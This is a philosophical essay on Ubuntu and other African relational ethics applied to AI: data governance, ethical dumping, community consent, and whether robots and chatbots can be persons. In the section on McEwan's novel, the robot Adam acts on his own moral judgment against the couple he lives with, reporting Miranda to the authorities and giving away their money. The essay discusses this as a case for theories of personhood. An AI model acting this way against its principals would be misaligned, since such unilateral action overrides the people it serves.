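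The connection with Ubuntu needs more argument than Nyamnjoh gives it. Dyer (2024), in *Ubuntu and the More-Than-Human*, observes that the maxim most closely associated with Ubuntu concerns relations between human beings. To extend it to the river, one has to add that the dead and the unborn belong to the community, or that the river does. Citizens who do not believe this have no reason to accept the duty on those grounds. A government could still give weight to the residents' belief, as planners already do with cemeteries.

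Ubuntu is also not the only alternative to seeing nature as a resource. *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) credits Indigenous perspectives with drawing attention to AI's environmental effects and to solidarity between species, and separately mentions Ubuntu as a route to less extractive technology. Some Western environmental philosophers also hold that nature matters for its own sake.

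Nyamnjoh thinks that Mensah and van Wynsberghe also offer a robust critique of "ethical dumping", the practice of putting data extraction zones, digital waste sites and other AI infrastructure in Africa because regulation there is weak. People usually blame insufficient consent or a failure to follow the rules, but Mensah and van Wynsberghe argue that the practice violates interdependence and solidarity. In their view, a European firm that sends worn-out servers to a yard outside Accra wrongs the people who breathe the smoke when workers burn the cables, even if all its paperwork is in order. This usefully corrects anyone who thinks that legality settles the matter, but few ethical theories say that it does. European research officials already used the similar phrase "ethics dumping" in the 2010s for moving research to poorer countries to avoid ethical restrictions at home.

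Nyamnjoh calls this reframing "deep and forceful" but complains that it "remains light on procedural detail" and does not explain how the values would change institutions, mechanisms or policy tools. The complaint is fair, and the detail matters because data centres are already being built. Obia (2025), in *Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns*, counts at least 226 operating in 39 African countries. Obia also reports an analysis of 14 AI strategies, which found that they almost entirely neglect energy use, environmental impact and the exploitation of labour.

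African AI strategies also give little procedural detail for more familiar ideas such as sustainability. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Green AI Governance in Africa*, Nigeria's strategy makes sustainability a guiding principle but, like most African strategies, has no concrete plan for acting on it. Such a plan could limit how much water a data centre may draw in a dry month, or require exporters to take back equipment that no longer works. Nyamnjoh does not propose measures like these, and his account of relational integrity is open to the same criticism, since he never says who would carry out the collective oversight.

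### What Ubuntu adds to other relational views

Nyamnjoh writes of relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu" and names feminist ethics beside it, so he is mainly arguing against liberal individualism, not Western thought as a whole. In his conclusion, he also presents Ubuntu as an alternative to utilitarian frameworks. That needs a separate argument, because a utilitarian has no special attachment to individual control of data and might pool everyone's medical records without consent if the benefits were large enough, which is almost the opposite of the danger he finds in liberalism.

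Nyamnjoh includes other relational views, which makes it harder to say what Ubuntu contributes. Someone who had never heard of Ubuntu could accept all three of his reasons about data. Ruttkamp-Bloem arrives at similar conclusions mainly through Abeba Birhane's relational ethics, which starts with the needs of the people whom technology harms most, and through the literature on data justice and design justice. Omotoso (2025) notes that some African feminist theorists describe a new ethic without naming it. Nyamnjoh finds the reverse in writing on Ubuntu and AI, which suggests that the name may add little to the analysis.

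Ubuntu's most distinctive contribution may be that it counts ancestors and descendants as members of the community. Care ethics usually begins with people who look after one another now. If the unborn are also members, the people running Nomsa's study owe something to the grandchildren who will inherit her variant, which is a reason to limit how long the company may keep her data. Liberals can care about future people too, but under Ubuntu the obligation comes from an existing relationship, and those running the study would have to consider it from the start.

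### Protecting people who disagree

In the Afrika Techno Policy essay, Nyamnjoh does not explain what should happen to someone who disagrees with the community. Ruttkamp-Bloem supports data sovereignty, meaning the right of African people to govern data about themselves, but warns that some governments could use it to violate freedom of thought, opinion, movement and association.

Her idea of "data communities" could also help in smaller communities. These are overlapping groups, such as a bank's customers, people applying for healthcare or speakers of Tshivenda. One person can belong to several, and the members of each should determine how they benefit. Nomsa would then be a patient and a teacher as well as a resident of the town, and no chief or committee could speak for her in everything. But somebody would still have to decide which community has the final say when two disagree.

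One solution is to require the community's consent as well as the individual's, which Odero and colleagues say is often necessary in health research. Nomsa could then stay out of a study that the town approves, but the elders could stop a gay man in the same town from joining an HIV study that they consider shameful. He needs a right to take part against their wishes. The town could keep its veto over research that would expose residents in general, but have no power to stop him from joining a study that publishes nothing about the town.

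These protections are individual rights. Nyamnjoh wants to shift from "a logic of individual rights" to responsibility and care for others. But without such rights, the widow who farms beside the proposed mine and the man who wants to join the HIV study would depend on the goodwill of whoever speaks for their community. Adding responsibilities to the rights would be better than replacing the rights with them.

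## African relational accounts of robots and chatbots as persons

Nyamnjoh has published no view on whether an AI could be a person. He mentions relational personhood once in his Afrika Techno Policy essay, in a list of ideas that writers take from Ubuntu. He does not discuss the philosophers who have applied relational personhood to machines. Those philosophers disagree about what makes anyone a person, including a human being.

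### Menkiti and Metz on what makes a person

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave one of the best-known statements of the view that people achieve personhood by degrees. He argued in 1984 that nobody is born a full person and that people become persons as society gradually takes them in, so the old are generally more fully persons than the young. Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, illustrates this sense of "person" with a story about Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, who called Margaret Thatcher "truly a person". Kaunda meant this as high praise, but it confused his guests, who already knew that she was human.

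Wareham calls this "maximal" personhood. He contrasts it with "minimal" personhood, a threshold above which a being has the high moral status that people usually grant to humans, including a right to life. A hospital deciding which of two patients gets its only dialysis machine needs to know about the threshold, and Menkiti did not intend his account to supply it. Wareham knew of nobody who had made basic rights depend on moral excellence.

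Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, draws on African sources for a threshold account in which moral status depends on a being's capacity for communal relationships. These relationships combine identity, which means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and pursuing shared goals, with solidarity, which means caring how others fare and acting for their sake. A being is a subject of such relationships if it can itself identify with others and show them solidarity. It is an object of them if typical human beings can identify with it and care about it, whether or not it can respond.

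A rock is neither a subject nor an object. An antelope is an object, because people can sympathise with it and help it, but it cannot return their concern. Beings with the strongest capacities to be both subject and object have the highest status, and Wareham calls them persons. Metz also allows degrees among objects. If people who knew all the facts could identify with dogs much more easily than with mice, dogs would have higher status. For the same reason, he ranks a human with severe dementia above an animal with similar mental abilities.

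A healthy man who has quarrelled with everyone and lives alone is failing as a person on Menkiti's account. He still has full moral status on Metz's account, because he could live in community with others even if he never does.

Wareham asks whether Metz's account would give a bad-tempered animal lower status than a friendly one, and whether people whom others find hard to like would count for less. Metz counts only large differences, and he bases status on what people could feel if they were fully informed, not on what they happen to feel. These qualifications help, but they still leave a being's status partly dependent on the sympathies of others.

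### Wareham's case for artificial persons

Wareham argues that Metz's account could admit machines as persons, though it seems to leave little room for them because it measures every being by its relationships with typical humans. He first rejects the simpler view that only members of the human species can be persons. That view cannot explain, for example, why it would be wrong to save a baby born without a brain if doing so caused another human being to die. Metz requires certain capacities rather than human biology, so Wareham considers whether a machine could have them.

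A machine that behaved as if it felt togetherness with people and sympathy for them might still feel neither. Ned Block and John Searle have argued that a computer could produce all the right responses without understanding anything. Wareham replies that some future AI may be partly organic, so their arguments might not apply to it. He also thinks it is worse to deny moral status wrongly than to grant it wrongly, as the refusal to treat slaves as equals was far worse than the ancient Egyptians' reverence for cats. Finally, he doubts that anyone could build a convincing fake, citing Mark Bedau's calculation that an unthinking device able to pass for human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are elementary particles in the universe.

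Bedau's point no longer helps much, because it applies to a device that stores an answer for every possible conversation. Today's chatbots generate answers from patterns in a very large body of text, and can write a moving letter of condolence without storing every letter anyone might need. It may be an open question whether they feel anything, but a warm reply is now poor evidence that they do.

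Wareham's comparison of the two errors is better, though he concedes that it holds only if other things are equal. Wrongly granting status can also do harm. The historian Diodorus, for example, reports that an Egyptian crowd killed a Roman for killing a cat.

To be a person on Metz's account, a machine would also have to be something people can identify with. Wareham points out that audiences sympathise with the artificial characters in *Blade Runner*, *Chappie* and *Westworld*, but this is weak evidence because human actors play them. The research he cites on people who treat robots as companions and partners is more convincing. If a machine could care about people, it is hard to believe that nobody could care about it.

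So Wareham shows that if a machine were a genuine subject, Metz's account would give no good reason to exclude it. When he first published the argument in 2021, his main example of how such a machine might arise was the EU-funded Human Brain Project, which aimed to reverse-engineer a human brain by 2023. The project ended in 2023 without doing so. Wareham adds that creating artificial persons would raise moral concerns like those about creating human beings, and that researchers should plan how to welcome these artificial persons.

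### Klara and Adam

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) argue that personhood depends on how a being actually lives with others, and they develop this view through two robots from novels. Atuire was once a visiting research fellow at the EthicsLab, where Nyamnjoh works, but that is not evidence that Nyamnjoh agrees with him.

Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is an "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has arranged for Klara to become Josie if the girl dies. Klara decides that this could never have worked, because what made Josie special was in the people who loved her. Jecker and colleagues find a similar idea in Ubuntu. They agree that Klara could not have become Josie, but they think Klara is a person in her own right because she has a place in the family, is kind and loyal, and people are fond of her. Her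 personhood has little to do with technical sophistication. The manager of the shop that sold Klara recalls that customers never took to a more advanced model.

Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, lives with a couple called Charlie and Miranda. He discovers that Miranda once lied in court to convict a man who had raped her closest friend. Adam reports her, although he knows a criminal record may stop the couple from adopting Mark, a small boy they have fostered. Miranda goes to prison. Adam also gives away the money he has earned for the couple, which they have come to depend on. Charlie smashes his head with a hammer. Alan Turing, who is still alive in the novel, tells Charlie that Adam was sentient, meaning he could have experiences such as pain.

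A Kantian would probably regard Adam as a person because he can reason about morality, and a utilitarian probably would because Adam can suffer. Jecker and colleagues think both would be less sure about Klara. They argue that Klara is a person by the standards of Ubuntu, but that Adam is not, because he judged the people around him without showing them loyalty or mercy.

This interpretation of Adam is disputable. In the novel he falls in love with Miranda and writes her haiku. Jecker and colleagues themselves mention that the couple later miss him and agree that he cared for them in his own way. He might well be a person on Metz's account, since he seems capable of close relationships even if he handled this one badly.

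Jecker and colleagues also combine the two senses of personhood that Wareham separates. They use "person" for a being with high moral standing. They accept that a human being who fails to achieve personhood lacks full moral status, though they insist that this human being still matters morally. Their theory counts Klara as a person, but it gives the man who has quarrelled with everyone less standing because of his character, which is a serious drawback.

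Their treatment of sentience is also hard to accept. They argue that a being can matter without feeling anything, and cite duties to ancestors and the views of environmental philosophers who value whole ecosystems. This may show that Klara could matter even if she feels nothing, but it doesn't justify ranking Adam, who can suffer, below her.

The Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, hold that any being in a relationship with a human deserves respect. Jecker and colleagues infer that people may reprogram, restrain or even destroy a dangerous robot, but that Charlie was wrong to attack the robot Adam in a rage.

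### Gordon's objections and the forced choice

John-Stewart Gordon, a philosopher who thinks a machine with human-level moral reasoning should have full moral and legal standing, wrote a critical commentary on the paper. Jecker and colleagues replied in *Two Steps Forward* (2022). They disagree with Gordon about the ethical significance of intelligence, what "pro-social" means, and what justifies putting humans before pro-social robots. Jecker and colleagues had already taken a position on all three in their original paper.

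They say that Klara could have been a person with far less intelligence, as long as she could still relate well to others. They count rationality as necessary for personhood, but only because kindness and loyalty require some thought. A friend who cannot tell what is good for Josie cannot help her much. Their disagreement with someone like Gordon is therefore about whether intelligence is enough for personhood.

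They use "pro-social" to mean virtues such as generosity, friendliness and compassion. This excludes a robot that helped its human friends commit terrible crimes, however close they were, but leaves Adam's case unclear. He gave money to charity and told the truth about a false statement made in court, so he could be called pro-social towards strangers but disloyal at home. A woman who reported her brother's fraud would face the same complaint from her family. If loyalty to those closest to us always came first, the village elders who accuse a dissenting widow of disturbing the harmony could use the theory against her.

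Jecker and colleagues say that if only one of Josie and Klara can survive, humans and robots alike should save Josie, other things being equal. They justify this by arguing that moral standing depends on how well a being relates to humans. They reject an appeal to the special ties among members of the same kind because it would let robots put other robots first.

They then imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human could. She might rank below humans, equal to them or above them. If she were equal, it would sometimes be right to toss a coin to choose between her and a human. They rank her below humans because "our standpoint is a human one". They make an exception when the choice is between her and someone like Hitler, because the destruction he caused outweighs the usual preference for a human.

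This answer does not follow from their theory. If beings are measured by how well they relate to humans, Klara-Q+ does better than Josie's mother, and the fact that humans do the measuring is an odd reason to rank Klara-Q+ lower. They also agree with Gordon that what a being is made of has no moral significance in itself. They might do better to rely on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea, which they cite, that humans owe one another something because of the "tie of birth" between them. But if ties are what matter, Josie's mother may have a closer one to Klara than to a stranger in the next town, and it is unclear why she should save the stranger rather than Klara.

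Jecker and colleagues give a real example of the attitude they describe. American soldiers in Iraq used robots called PackBots to defuse bombs. The soldiers gave damaged robots medals, organised missions to recover them and held funerals for them, but kept sending robots to do the jobs most likely to kill a human. The example shows that people can honour a machine and still value a human life more, but not that the machine deserved the honour.

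### Naidoo on chatbots

Jecker and colleagues accept that today's robots are not like Klara. However, people can already confide in chatbots and get consoling replies. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) considers what happens to people who deal with chatbots instead of with one another. Nyamnjoh and Timcke raise a similar question about what kind of human subject AI produces.

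Naidoo, who studies technology and society at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues that Ubuntu calls for mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability. In Wits University's *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?* (2026), Naidoo explains that conversations with a chatbot are one-sided because it cannot be vulnerable in return, forgive anyone or carry a moral burden. Someone used to a companion that is always polite and easy to reset may lose patience with the way friends disappoint each other, apologise and try again.

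Naidoo supports this claim about habits with philosophical argument rather than measurements. The effect could also be the opposite. A shy student might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with her father.

Naidoo also worries about who will still get to deal with human beings. A woman in a wealthy part of Johannesburg might see a psychologist every week while a woman in rural Limpopo gets an app. Naidoo calls this kind of division "relational apartheid". The app may be much better than nothing, and Naidoo accepts that such tools can help where professionals are scarce. But people may come to regard the arrangement as normal, and a health department that has bought the app may stop trying to hire a psychologist. Naidoo also mentions Salesforce, an American software company that has cut thousands of support jobs as AI agents have taken on more customer queries,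 though AI may not account for all the cuts.

One can worry about one-sided conversations without appealing to Ubuntu. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, starts from dignity and self-respect, and also holds that chatbots imitate human language without the capacities needed for real respect between persons. Ubuntu contributes more to the argument about unequal access. If people become persons through other persons, the woman in Limpopo loses more than comfort or good service when a machine replaces the people who would have helped her.

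Naidoo's view conflicts with the idea that a social role is enough for some moral standing. Suppose a widower talks every evening to a chatbot that remembers his wife's name and persuades him to phone his daughter. Jecker and colleagues hold that every social being has some standing because of its place in a community. They also cite Meacham and Studley, who argue that a robot can care for someone through its expressive behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. On this view, the chatbot could deserve some respect. Naidoo thinks that developers can design AI to support communities in ways compatible with Ubuntu, but that AI cannot itself have ubuntu. According to Naidoo, anyone who thinks it can misunderstands both what persons are and the social history from which the tradition came.

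If the company deletes the chatbot without warning, it may well wrong Themba. To show that it also wrongs the chatbot, one would have to identify something that is good or bad for the chatbot itself. The chatbot's role in Themba's life does not show this, since his wedding ring also has an important role in his life and cannot be wronged. Naidoo therefore seems to have the stronger argument about present chatbots, though the appeal to history is weaker than the point about vulnerability. A newcomer from Peru has no share in the history of Ubuntu either, but she can be hurt and can learn to live by Ubuntu. Wareham's conditional claim still stands, because a machine that really cared about Themba would have something to lose.

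### Who owns and profits from the machines

Nyamnjoh has not applied his test for reframing to any of this work. The test's first question is whether Ubuntu changes what is ethically at stake. Jecker and colleagues do well on it because they look at a robot's life with others instead of its reasoning or capacity to suffer, and so reach unusual verdicts on Klara and Adam. They acknowledge, though, that the Western philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel had already proposed relational views of robots. Wareham's account changes less, because a Kantian could also accept that an AI might be a person.

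They have much less to offer on power, which Nyamnjoh wants Ubuntu to shift. Jecker and colleagues object to designing robots to predict and modify people's behaviour for profit, and they blame some of the harm robots do on the companies that steer the robots' design. They say that humans can and should do better, but they don't say who would make a company change its product. Klara begins in a shop and ends in a junkyard, but they don't discuss whether anyone may own or sell her if she is a person.

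A contributor to a BMJ blog objects that relational accounts do not separate a person in the moral sense, who deserves respect, from a legal person, who holds rights and duties. The distinction matters because a company is already a legal person. Themba's chatbot could have some moral standing and still be the company's property.

A company could turn the relational criterion to its advantage. If affection helps make a machine a person, the firm best at getting customers attached to its machines will have the strongest claim to be producing persons. If a regulator ordered the maker of Themba's chatbot to remove the features that keep him talking late into the night, the maker could object that this would injure a member of Themba's household. Jecker and colleagues could answer that a machine designed to hold his attention for profit is not pro-social, but someone outside the company would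 have to inspect the chatbot to find out whether it was designed that way.

Naidoo's argument about access to human beings comes closest to changing a decision. It could support a rule that any clinic or bank using a chatbot must let people reach a member of staff within a fixed time, at no extra cost. That would help the woman in Limpopo, but it would not affect who profits from Themba's evening conversations. Those conversations are data, and some are about his daughter, who never agreed to their use.
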